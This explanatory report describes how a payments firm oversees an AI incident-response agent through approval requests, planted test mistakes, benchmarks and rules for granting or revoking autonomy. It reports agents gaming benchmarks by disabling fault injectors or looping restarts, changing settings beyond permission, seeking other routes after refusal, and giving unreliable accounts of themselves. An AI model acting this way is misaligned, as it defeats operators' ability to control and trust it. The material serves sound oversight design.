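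To test this, Wu and colleagues hid harmful code inside tools that users had asked the agent to run. They paired each of the 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that had the same request and command. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six other systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On a separate set of 682 tasks, the figures were 6.7% and at least 14.8%.

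The twins show why the reports helped. With the report, the reviewer wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Without it, the same model blocked 61.8%, because the command looked suspicious and the model had no way to check whether it was harmful. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It has two versions of each of 142 tasks, one in which an action is authorized and one in which it is forbidden. In 140 of these pairs, the starting information is identical, so a reviewer can decide correctly only by looking at the state of the system.

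Caper's approver is a model, so the study doesn't show that reports would help a tired engineer. Larch also couldn't copy the design for a drain, because a drain has no effect until it moves live traffic. Larch's dry run and capacity check can only predict the result. When Wu and colleagues replaced the observed effects with a model's predictions, harm stayed low, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Larch's prediction should be more dependable because it comes from simple arithmetic on measured load.

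### Why people still review production changes

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Yet Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its earlier article says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes.

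In the study where people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the testers were answering a long stream of mostly trivial requests. That result may not apply here, because this advice concerns a few important requests. A person may also know things that no automated reviewer has access to. Larch's engineer might know that a large shop is about to start a sale, or that a colleague is about to restart cell D.

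Larch therefore uses both kinds of reviewer. The automated reviewer examines each Tier 2 proposal before the engineer does, but cannot approve it. If it objects, the request includes the objection, and the engineer has to type a reason for going ahead. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the automated approver typically took about three seconds. During an outage that loses 100 payments a minute, a delay that long would cost Larch less than $2.

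### An approval request at Larch

Suppose 40% of the payments in cell C start to fail on another weekday afternoon. The rollback script restores the previous release, but payments keep failing. The agent proposes a drain at 14:10, and the on-call engineer receives this request:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Action** | Drain cell C. Its share of traffic falls from 25% to zero, a quarter at a time. |
| **Effect** | Load on cells A, B and D rises from 60% to 80%. If one of them then failed, the other two would be at 120%. |
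| **Evidence for** | 40% of payments are failing in cell C and under 0.1% in the other cells, as of 14:09. Rolling back the latest release did not help. |
| **Evidence against** | Error messages also mention the database. The database's own checks are normal. |
| **Authority** | The agent may propose draining one cell at a time, during an open incident, at 50–75% load. No other drain is in progress. |
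| **Undo** | Traffic can return within a minute. Payments lost in the meantime cannot be recovered. |
| **Cost of waiting** | About 100 failed payments a minute. |
| **Alternative** | Halve cell C's traffic. Load on the other cells would rise to 70%. |
| **Expires** | 14:15 |

The request describes effects because commands are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the user had seen an approval request that did not make the effects clear. The line about undoing the action follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions. The request also covers the whole drain, so the engineer judges one plan instead of judging each quarter of the traffic separately. The actuation service then checks that each step matches the plan.

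The service fills in every figure from its own measurements, and the agent writes only the two lines of evidence, with links to the source data. An agent that has picked the wrong cell will usually have a fluent explanation for its choice. An attacker could also exploit the engineer's trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

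Before the request opens, the engineer sees a graph of all four cells and selects the one that is failing. If the engineer picks cell B and the agent has proposed draining cell C, the service shows the mismatch and waits. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the agent's, because an answer already on the screen influences them. This step might take ten seconds, and 17 payments might be lost in that time. Nobody has tested it on incident approvals, so Larch will have to test whether it helps.

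The approval request goes to one person, the on-call engineer for payments, who has the authority and knowledge to refuse it. If an engineer asked the agent for the change, such as shutting down an unused machine to save money, someone else approves it. Database rollbacks need two approvals, but a second approver helps less than people might expect. If each approver independently caught 13.6% of mistakes, together they would catch about 25%, or fewer if the second trusted the first.

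Larch also limits each engineer to ten requests a shift and sends any more to a second engineer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and finds that sending them every action can be less safe than sending them only some. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, and the limit of ten is Larch's own guess.

An approval request made during an outage expires after five minutes. The engineer judges it by what the graphs showed when it arrived, and the service's final capacity check cannot test whether that judgement still holds. A request to shut down an unused machine can stay open until the end of the working day.

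If nobody answers within two minutes, the service phones the second on-call engineer. After five minutes the request lapses, and Larch treats this as a refusal. The agent can keep investigating, but it has to submit a new request with fresh figures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes the general principle that an agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Waiting loses $30 a minute in fees, but approving drains by default would let the agent act alone whenever nobody was watching.

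When the engineer refuses a change, they give a reason, such as "wrong cell" or "not enough evidence". *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so the service holds any further change to cell C until the engineer has seen it.

The request has no "always allow" button. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had switched off approvals at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. People may do this because they trust the agent or because they just want the interruptions to stop. Larch waits until no payments are failing to decide what the agent may do without approval.

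### Measuring approvers with planted mistakes

Larch still doesn't know what share of wrong proposals its own engineers catch, because real mistakes are too rare for it to measure this. At a 2% error rate, a hundred requests would contain about two wrong proposals.

The team therefore plants mistakes, as Anthropic did with its testers. About once a week, the service sends an engineer a request with a known flaw. It might propose draining cell B when the evidence points to cell C, use a load reading that is twenty minutes old, or cite an incident that has already ended. Approving the request changes nothing in the live system. The engineer then learns it was a test and sees the flaw.

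An engineer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore recommends counting false alarms as well as misses, using a measure from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of flawed requests that the engineer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound requests rejected. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. An engineer who rejects 80% of flawed requests and 10% of sound ones scores 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. An engineer who rejects 80% of both scores zero, because the rejections don't depend on whether a request is flawed. Larch's cost rule, which uses only the hit rate, would rate the two engineers equally.

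Larch's engineers have caught ten of twenty planted mistakes. Their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but even the low end is above the one in six that makes a three-minute approval worthwhile for a drain. Larch would need far more planted mistakes to compare individual engineers or to tell whether a new layout for the request had helped them catch more.

Larch never sends a test during a real outage, because distracting the engineer for a minute could lose 100 payments. It sends them on quiet days and in drills that replay old incidents, when engineers are probably more careful than they would be during an outage at three in the morning. The measured rate is therefore likely to be too high.

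Each planted mistake also goes through the automated reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the people miss. In Anthropic's experiment, both missed 110 of 1,053, or about 10%. If Larch's engineers catch mistakes that its automated reviewer misses, the second check is worth their time. If they add as little as Anthropic's testers did, Larch should change what the approval request shows them or stop relying on their approval.

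Mitchell and colleagues warn that planted tests are also a form of workplace surveillance. People who know that a score matters may learn to spot the tests instead of the mistakes. Larch keeps the results out of performance reviews. An engineer who misses two tests in a row hands approvals to a colleague for the rest of the shift, and if several engineers miss the same flaw, the team rewrites the request.

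## Raising and lowering an agent's authority on its record

Larch plants mistakes to measure how often its engineers catch a bad proposal. To decide whether the agent may act without asking them, Larch also needs to know how often the agent's proposals are bad. Under the cost rule, the agent's error rate must be below 4% before it may roll back a cell alone, and below about 0.7% before it may drain a cell alone at 60% load.

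Promotion raises the agent's autonomy level for one kind of action, and demotion lowers it. Both should depend on evidence about that action, some of which a team can collect before the agent changes anything.

### Benchmarks of simulated outages

A benchmark for these agents is a set of practice incidents with known causes. Researchers set up an application, break it, and score what the agent does.

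In Jha's *ITBench*, agents built on the best models of 2025 resolved only 11.4% of the site reliability scenarios, but early benchmarks like this one were easy to fool. ITBench counts an incident as mitigated once its alert clears. AIOpsLab, another benchmark from 2025, checks that every service is running again. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple loop of restarts would pass eight of 18 ITBench mitigation problems, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the defect. In both benchmarks, an agent could also find the program injecting the fault and switch it off.

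SREGym hides that program and checks the state of the live system. Its 90 problems include faults in disks and operating systems, and researchers can add noise, which is brief disturbances unrelated to the real fault. The best agent that Clark and colleagues tested, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model, correctly diagnosed and fixed 60.7% of problems without noise and 53.7% with it. OpenAI's Codex succeeded on 58% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 15% of those with new kinds of failure. The size of that drop is uncertain, because there were only 13 new problems and Claude Code did nearly as well on them as on the old ones when noise was present. In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally failed to return data. The two agents examined on that problem never checked the disk, and both attributed the failure to the application.

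Knowing about site reliability engineering (SRE) is much easier than doing it. Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% on a test of SRE knowledge by Rootly, a company that sells incident management software.

Three newer benchmarks measure different parts of the job. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) covers diagnosis only. The agent searches saved data from 59 incidents and lists the components at fault. It scores zero if it misses any of them, and loses marks for each component it wrongly names. The best score was 47% in May 2026 and, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, 56.2% by late November.

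In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. The agent woke every two minutes and had to work out which alerts in a stream belonged together. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for grouping alerts and finding causes. A simple rule-based runbook came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The test was harsh because each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes. The team also chose cheap models to keep each run under $8.

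*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what Larch needs. It runs 20 tasks on full business applications under steady traffic. A repair passes only if the service stays healthy for three minutes afterwards, the fix survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent has changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Best score | Reported by |
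|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | Diagnoses and fixes one incident in a live system | 60.7% | Clark and colleagues |
| ITBench-AA | Finds the cause in saved data | 56.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| SRE-Marathon | Handles about sixty overlapping faults | 41.3 out of 100 | Tian and colleagues |
| Incident-Arena | Repairs a live system without side effects | 64.3% | Fu and colleagues |

A good score on one benchmark does not predict a good score on another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads ITBench-AA but passed only 37% of its Incident-Arena runs. GPT-6 Astra has the top score on Incident-Arena but is not in the top three on ITBench-AA.

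Larch learns more from the failures in Incident-Arena than from the scores. In 55% of runs the agent took every action in the reference solution, but 41% of those runs failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too early, for example while a backlog of requests was still draining. In most of the others, it did too much. In 38 runs, the agent fixed a connection limit and then raised it past the safe maximum. Larch therefore counts a mitigation as a success only after the service has stayed healthy for ten minutes, and its actuation service blocks further changes during that time unless failures rise again.

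In 448 of the 3,000 runs (15%), the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change. Larch's actuation service would refuse such requests, so the figure is mostly evidence that the service is needed.

Larch can't learn from any of these benchmarks how often an agent would drain a healthy cell. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of live benchmarks, only AIOpsLab includes cases where the right response is to change nothing, and only in part, so the others don't penalize an agent that always acts. The benchmarks also use applications other than Larch's, and they score a failure to fix a fault the same as a repair that makes it worse. Larch uses the scores to choose an agent but not to set its authority.

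### Replaying incidents and running silently

Larch's own past incidents are a better guide to its system. In a replay, the agent receives the alert and data from an old incident and proposes a response.

Incident data has to be saved at the time of the incident. The monitoring company Datadog tried rerunning its agent's investigations on live systems, but the systems had changed and the underlying signals had expired, so it built an offline replay system instead. Larch now keeps a copy of the logs, graphs and change records from two hours before each incident to two hours after. It removes the postmortem and the responders' chat from what the agent can search, since either would reveal the answer.

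A replay doesn't change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent proposes draining cell B when cell C was at fault, the saved graphs still show payments recovering at 14:26, when the engineer drained cell C. So a replay can test the agent's first decision fairly, but not its later ones. The agent may also need a log that nobody saved.

In silent operation, often called shadow mode, the agent investigates each real alert as it arrives and records the action it would have taken, but has no permission to take it. Nobody sees the proposal until the incident is over, so it can't influence the engineer. The agent works with live data, including false alarms, which the benchmarks mostly lack.

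Silent operation saves no work, however, because the on-call engineer still gets paged, as Komodor, a company that sells tools for running Kubernetes, notes. It also doesn't show what the agent's action would have done. If the agent would have drained cell C at 14:09 and the engineer drained it at 14:26, the agent was probably right. If the agent would have rolled back the release instead, that might have worked too, but somebody has to judge whether it would have. Larch has few incidents, so several months of silent operation might give it only a dozen drains to examine.

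### What counts as a correct mitigation

Each of these tests needs an answer key. Google sorts its answers into three grades, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Programs produce the bronze answers by labeling incidents with rules of thumb. Programs also produce the silver answers, but these must meet a minimum standard of quality, and Google calibrates its confidence in them against answers that experts have checked. Human experts have verified the gold answers.

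Bronze answers are easy to collect in large numbers, but they can make an agent look more accurate than it is. Suppose the agent's mitigation matches the bronze answer in 960 of 1,000 incidents, for an apparent error rate of 4%. Experts check 100 of the matches and find five in which the agent and the bronze answer were both wrong. They check all 40 mismatches and find ten in which the agent was right. The agent was therefore right in about 0.95 × 960 + 10 = 922 incidents, and its error rate is close to 8%.

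Google calls the two results observed precision and true precision. To estimate the difference, it has experts check incidents sampled from different groups, so that they see unusual kinds as well as common ones.

Much of the gold data comes from on-call engineers' responses to the system's suggestions about what ended an incident. This is efficient, but an engineer who is glad the outage is over may accept a suggestion that is slightly wrong. To check a tenth of these responses, Larch asks a second engineer to judge the incident from the saved data without seeing the first engineer's answer.

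Google runs its agents on recent incidents every night and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version. A language model grades the investigation, and a fixed program scores the mitigation. The mitigation counts as correct only if its parameters, such as which program to roll back and to which version, exactly match the gold answer.

Requiring an exact match makes sense because much of the danger is in the parameters. If the agent proposes "roll back the payment service" and an engineer supplies the cell and the version, the engineer has done the part that could go wrong. An agent acting alone has to supply them itself. However, exact matching also marks some good answers wrong. In Larch's Tuesday incident, draining cell C and rolling back its release would both have stopped the failures, but only the drain matches what the engineer did. Larch's answer key can therefore list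 more than one acceptable action, each with exact parameters.

A model may be good enough to grade the investigation. Clark and colleagues compared their model grader with a human expert on 100 diagnoses, and the two agreed on 95. Two other models agreed with the expert on 85 and 88. Clark and colleagues' grader is accurate enough to compare versions of an agent, but it is wrong one time in twenty, so it can't confirm an error rate below 1%.

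### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent has made 75 rollback proposals and every one was right. Its error rate may still be above zero, because an agent that is wrong 2% of the time has about a one in five chance of the same record.

If the error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* correct proposals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Larch asks how high *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, with less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

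*p* = 3 / *n*

If an agent completes n trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 4% after 75 clean trials, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as many clean trials.

One mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. To show an error rate below 4%, the agent needs 75 trials with no mistakes, about 120 with one, or about 160 with two.

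Larch counts every trial since the last re-test, including the mistakes. Resetting the count to zero after each mistake and waiting for 75 clean trials in a row would eventually let a bad agent through, even though it might seem stricter. An agent that is wrong 4% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting its first 75 trials right, but if it keeps trying, it will get 75 right in a row after about 510 trials on average.

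The bound doesn't use anything Larch knew beforehand. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which describes what the team believed before the trials, and updates it with the results. A common prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which works as if the team had already seen *a* mistakes and *b* correct proposals. Its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Larch starts with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean error rate of 10%. The agent then makes one mistake in 200 rollback trials, most of them drills. Larch adds the mistake to *a* and the 199 correct proposals to *b*, which gives Beta(2, 208). The new mean is 2/210, or about 0.95%. This is higher than the raw rate of 0.5% because the prior still has some weight.

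The mean alone isn't enough to justify promotion. Under Beta(2, 208), there is a 99.8% chance that the true error rate is below 4%, so the agent could roll back cells without asking. But there is about a 59% chance that the rate is above 0.67%, the limit for draining a cell at 60% load, so an agent with the same record on drains would still have to ask.

The prior matters most when there are few trials. If Larch had started with Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 20%, its estimate after 200 trials would have been 1.4% instead of 0.95%. After 20 clean trials, the estimate would be 6.7% with that prior and 3.3% with Larch's own, and the choice between them would decide whether the agent seemed good enough. To avoid arguing about the prior, Larch also requires the simple upper bound to meet the limit.

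### Actions too rare for a record

An action that Larch needs twice a month would take 12.5 years to reach 300 trials. The wait is even longer for actions with stricter limits.

| Action | Error rate must be below | Clean trials needed | How often Larch needs it | Time to collect the trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back one cell | 4% | 75 | Six times a month | About 1 year |
| Drain one cell at 60% load | 0.67% | 450 | Twice a month | About 19 years |
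| Roll back across a database change | 0.01% | 30,000 | Twice a year | 15,000 years |

The same things that make an action dangerous tend to make it rare, so an agent's record alone can't justify letting it take such actions. Larch will have changed its model, its software and most of its engineers long before the nineteen years are up.

Drills can supply more trials. Larch keeps a copy of its payment service for practice, breaks it in a different way each time, and lets the agent respond. It could run a hundred drills in a week. The drills test whether the agent reads the graphs correctly and picks the right cell. But Larch's engineers invent the faults, and the agent will do best on faults they could imagine. Larch accepts drills as most of the evidence for draining a cell below 50% load (Tier 1), but not for draining one at 60% (Tier 2).

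Reducing the harm from a mistaken drain works better than waiting for more trials. If Larch added a fifth cell, each cell's afternoon load would fall from 60% to 48%. Draining one would raise the other four to 60%, and if another then failed, the remaining three would be at 80%. The loss from a mistaken drain might fall from $30,000 to about $5,000. The limit on the error rate would then rise to 4%, and 75 trials would be enough.

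### Promotion and demotion at Microsoft

Malik gives the fullest published account of how an operator changes an agent's authority. The system repairs Microsoft's cloud network and has five trust levels, from offering advice to refining its own procedures. Microsoft promotes an agent on five measures:

- the share of incidents it resolves correctly without a person
- the average time from the start of an incident to a verified fix
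- the share of its actions that were unnecessary or wrong
- how often its changes have to be rolled back automatically
- how often people override its decisions

The agent must do better than a threshold on each of the five measures for a minimum period. As with Larch's worst-factor rule for risk, a good result on one measure can't make up for a bad result on another. An agent that fixes incidents quickly but often repairs healthy equipment stays at its current level of authority.

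Two of the measures are hard to interpret. Few rollbacks could mean that the agent is usually right, or that the checks after each change are weak. Few overrides could mean that people agree with the agent, or that they have stopped reading its proposals. If reviewers catch 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, they would correctly refuse only 1.4% of the proposals from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time.

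If the agent's failure rate for one category of incident passes a threshold within a set time, a circuit breaker automatically lowers its level for that category alone. If failures rise across all categories, a global breaker can return the whole system to giving advice only. Repeated overrides by people trigger a review, which may also end in demotion.

In the reported results, the system resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair, and none of those repairs affected customers.

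Malik doesn't report the number of incidents, so it is hard to know how strong the last result is. If 100 unnecessary repairs caused no customer impact, that would support an impact rate below 3%, while 10,000 would support a rate below 0.03%. Malik also omits the thresholds, so another team can copy the method but can't apply the same standard. There is no comparable human baseline either. The hours that engineers used to take may include harder incidents than the agent now handles, and nobody reports how often engineers repaired healthy equipment.

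A 5% rate of unnecessary actions would be too high for Larch, which requires less than 4% even for its easiest change, but it may be acceptable for network equipment with a spare. Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish no threshold for Google, saying only that an agent may act alone in specific, limited situations after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against gold answers.

### When Larch demotes the agent

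Larch has to choose its own thresholds. Bilal and colleagues suggest a written contract for each autonomy level that lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence it needs, and the checks and rollback duties that apply. Larch adds two lines to each entry in its action list, one for the evidence needed to promote the agent and one for what would get it demoted.

Whenever a mistaken action loses payments, that kind of action goes back to L2, where the agent has to ask before acting. The demotion takes effect immediately and lasts until the team has reviewed the incident. One mistake is weak evidence that the agent has got worse, but the review takes little work, and a faulty agent left in charge could do a lot of damage.

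Larch demotes an action after two harmless mistakes in any 20 trials. A given set of 20 has a 1.7% chance of triggering a demotion if the agent's true error rate is 1%, and a 61% chance if the rate has risen to 10%. The rule therefore seldom demotes a reliable agent's action, but it misses an unreliable agent about two times in five. At six rollbacks a month, Larch also needs over three months to accumulate 20 trials, so the rule suits a company of Microsoft's size much better.

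Larch also has a global breaker. If the agent makes mistakes with two kinds of action in the same week, every action returns to L2, because the mistakes probably share a cause, such as a broken monitoring feed.

Promotion is slower and happens in stages. When the agent first acts alone, an engineer reviews every action the next working day, similar to the "monitored" level in Microsoft's network system. After 50 such actions, the engineer reviews a random fifth of later ones. Some review has to continue indefinitely because the agent no longer has an approver who might notice its mistakes. Without review, Larch would learn only about mistakes that caused an outage.

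### How a good record can mislead

Easy cases dominate most records. Suppose 285 of the agent's 300 clean rollbacks followed a release that had obviously broken something, while the other 15 had an unclear cause. The whole record supports an error rate below 1%. The 15 difficult cases support only a rate below 18%, yet those are where an engineer's judgement would have helped most. An agent can also improve its record by handing every difficult case to a person. Larch keeps a separate count for incidents with conflicting evidence, and the agent still has to ask in those.

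Many trials may also be one trial repeated. If the agent restarts ten instances during one outage, all ten decisions rest on the same diagnosis, and they will tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of actions in each incident, and *ρ* is how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 300 restarts in groups of ten with a *ρ* of 0.5, the effective number is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. The upper bound is then 5.5% instead of 1%. Larch instead counts each incident as one trial, which is simpler.

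Approvers can unintentionally make an agent's record look better than it should. For example, an agent proposes draining cell B, and an engineer changes the target to cell C before approving it. The drain works, so the log records an approved action and a successful outcome, even though the engineer chose the cell. Larch counts any edit to the action, its target or its size as a failure by the agent, but allows changes to the wording.

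A record of outcomes has the same flaw even if nobody edits anything. If the agent is wrong in four proposals out of 100 and engineers refuse two of those four, only two wrong actions run, and the agent's error rate appears to be 2%. After promotion, all four would run. Larch therefore scores what the agent proposed, whether or not an engineer approved it.

An agent can fix a service without understanding what was wrong with it. In the SREGym tests, agents that had misdiagnosed the fault still fixed it between 22% and 62% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy. Others kept trying until something worked. Such fixes are useful in an outage, but they are a poor reason to expect the agent's next action to be right. Larch therefore records the diagnosis and the mitigation separately, and a trial counts towards promotion only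 if both are right.

### Re-testing after a change

An agent's record describes a particular model, with particular instructions and tools, working on a particular service. When any of these changes, the earlier record becomes less relevant.

SRE-Marathon shows how much the model matters. Tian and colleagues ran the same agent designs with two models and measured the harm to users as a percentage of the harm in a run where no agent acted.

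| Agent design | Harm with Kimi K2.5 | Harm with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| COCA | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 100.8% |

The first four designs left users worse off with one model than if the team had switched them off, but helped users with the other model. ReAct, a simple design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, showed the opposite pattern. Each figure averages only three runs, so the sizes of the effects are unreliable, but four designs all changing from harmful to helpful is hard to dismiss as chance.

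A better model can also make different mistakes. In Incident-Arena, the two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, while several others, including Claude Opus 5, more often changed settings they should have left alone. Replacing a model that tends to run out of time with one that tends to change the wrong settings could raise the average score and still make Larch's existing limits inadequate.

Larch's re-testing rule depends on what has changed.

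| Change | What happens to the agent's authority |
|---|---|
| New model, or new instructions or tools for the agent | Every action returns to L2 until it passes a re-test |
| New software or equipment that an action depends on | That action returns to L2 until it passes a re-test |
| Fewer than ten trials of an action in the past year | That action returns to L2 until it passes a re-test |

The re-test starts with replays of every stored incident, including all of the agent's past mistakes. The agent then goes through drills, and then makes live proposals that an engineer approves. Larch also logs the model version with each action and asks its supplier not to change the model without notice, because it couldn't apply the first row of the table without knowing when the model changed.

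Much of what the old record measured, such as the quality of the graphs and the actuation service, stays the same after a model change, so Larch keeps the old trials but counts each as a tenth of a trial. The record of one mistake in 200 becomes 0.1 mistakes in 20, and adding that to the original prior gives Beta(1.1, 28.9). The mean error rate rises from 0.95% to about 3.7%, and the upper bound is around 10%. The agent then needs about 50 clean trials to bring the bound back below 4%. The weight of a tenth is a judgement, and a team that changed only a sentence of the instructions might reasonably use a half.

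Larch takes 40 of the 50 trials from replays and drills and the last ten from live proposals. At six rollbacks a month, 50 live trials would take about eight months. The supplier would probably have released another model by then, so the agent would spend nearly all its time at L2. The mix is weaker evidence than Larch would like, which is one reason to delay an upgrade that offers no clear benefit.

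Running the new model silently beside the old one saves the engineers some of the work. If the two models propose the same action in 190 of 200 stored incidents, the engineers can learn which is better by examining only the other ten. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both models make, so Larch still needs the answer key.

### How people's trust moves

The engineers will form their own opinion of the agent, and it may not match the record. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) calls trust calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. Poorly calibrated trust leads people to rely on a machine when they shouldn't or ignore it when it could help. Trust should also be specific to the task. An engineer who has watched the agent roll back fifty releases has learned very little about whether it can drain a cell on a busy day, but may feel confident about both.

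*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how the behaviour of people using Anthropic's coding agent changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

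That is a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, which works for minutes at a time on files the user can restore. It suits Larch less well, because a staged drain takes about three minutes and an engineer can interrupt it only if they are awake and watching. The study also can't show that the extra trust was justified, because people who dislike the agent stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, and the models improved during the same period.

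People can lose trust in an agent as quickly as they gain it, and for equally poor reasons. They will remember one bad drain at three in the morning far longer than eighty good ones. They are just as likely to relax too soon after a failure. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the extra care that followed a visible failure had mostly disappeared after one correct task.

Every three months, Larch asks each engineer to estimate the agent's error rate for each kind of action before showing them the record. If the engineers guess 1% for drains at 60% load and the 24 trials support only "below 12%", they trust the agent more than the evidence justifies and should read its proposals more carefully. If they guess 20% for rollbacks and the record supports "below 4%", they are probably spending time on checks that no longer catch much. Neither guess changes the agent's level.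 An engineer who distrusts the agent for a reason the record doesn't capture, such as a near miss that nobody logged, can add the case to the replay set, which every later version must pass.

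## Assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong

Larch's cost rule lets the agent roll back a cell on its own if the agent's error rate is below 4%, so Larch has already accepted that some rollbacks will be wrong. It also needs to decide in advance who must prevent these mistakes, who must explain them, and who pays for any losses.

### One wrong drain

Suppose an engineer on Larch's monitoring team updates the dashboards one morning and accidentally swaps the labels of cells B and C. That afternoon, at 60% load, 40% of payments in cell C start to fail, but the graphs show the failures in cell B. The agent proposes draining B. The on-call engineer looks at the same graphs, picks B and approves.

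The drain raises failures from 100 a minute to 133, because cell C now handles a third of all payments instead of a quarter. Each step of the staged drain adds only about eight failures a minute, too few to stop the drain. Ten minutes pass before somebody finds the swapped labels, and by then the drain has caused nearly 300 payments to fail, in addition to those lost to the original fault.

"Who is responsible?" could mean four things here. One is what caused the drain. The label change, the agent's proposal and the approval all did, since the drain would not have happened if any one of them had been missing.

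Larch uses "responsibility" to mean a duty assigned in advance to a named person or team. For example, the monitoring team had a duty to check its labels after an update. Accountability is having to explain an outcome afterwards and bear its consequences. The on-call engineer can expect colleagues to ask about the approval, and the manager of the payments service can expect questions from the shops. Liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce. If Larch's contracts promise compensation for failed payments, the company owes it no matter which employee made the mistake.

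The agent helped to cause the drain, but it can't take on the other three. It has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose. Larch may demote it after a mistake, but that is a safety measure, like taking a faulty machine out of service. The agent can explain what it did, but the explanation may not be true. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls agents' accounts of themselves "a post-hoc mirage" and recommends relying on records that the surrounding systems make at the time.

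Courts hold companies liable even though a company, like an AI agent, has no feelings or body. But a company has assets and people who can change how it behaves. Some legal proposals would give AI systems a similar status, called electronic personhood. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that such schemes may compensate victims while drawing attention away from the people who could prevent the harm. An insurance fund in the agent's name could pay the shops, but it wouldn't give anyone at Larch a stronger reason to check the labels.

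### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

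A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Larch's agent raises the same problem even if its model never learns while in use, because nobody can list in advance the steps it will take.

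One reply is that such gaps are old and tolerable. In a version that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse when no one is to blame. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but ask who decides what is reasonable. If engineers set the standard, they may honestly conclude that they met it. For the same reason, courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence.

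Larch's own limits have this weakness. Its engineers calculated them from the company's lost fees and staff costs, leaving out the sales that shops lose. Including those sales would barely change the limit for a rollback during an outage, because shops also lose sales while the rollback waits for approval. But it would lower the limit for shutting down a machine that looks unused, where waiting costs the shops nothing. Larch therefore has someone outside the engineering team approve the limits.

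Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also reply that a person can be accountable for using a machine whose behavior they can't predict. A car company manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads is accountable for that decision. Likewise, whoever at Larch decided to allow up to 4% of rollbacks to be wrong is accountable for that decision, even though nobody there can say which ones will be.

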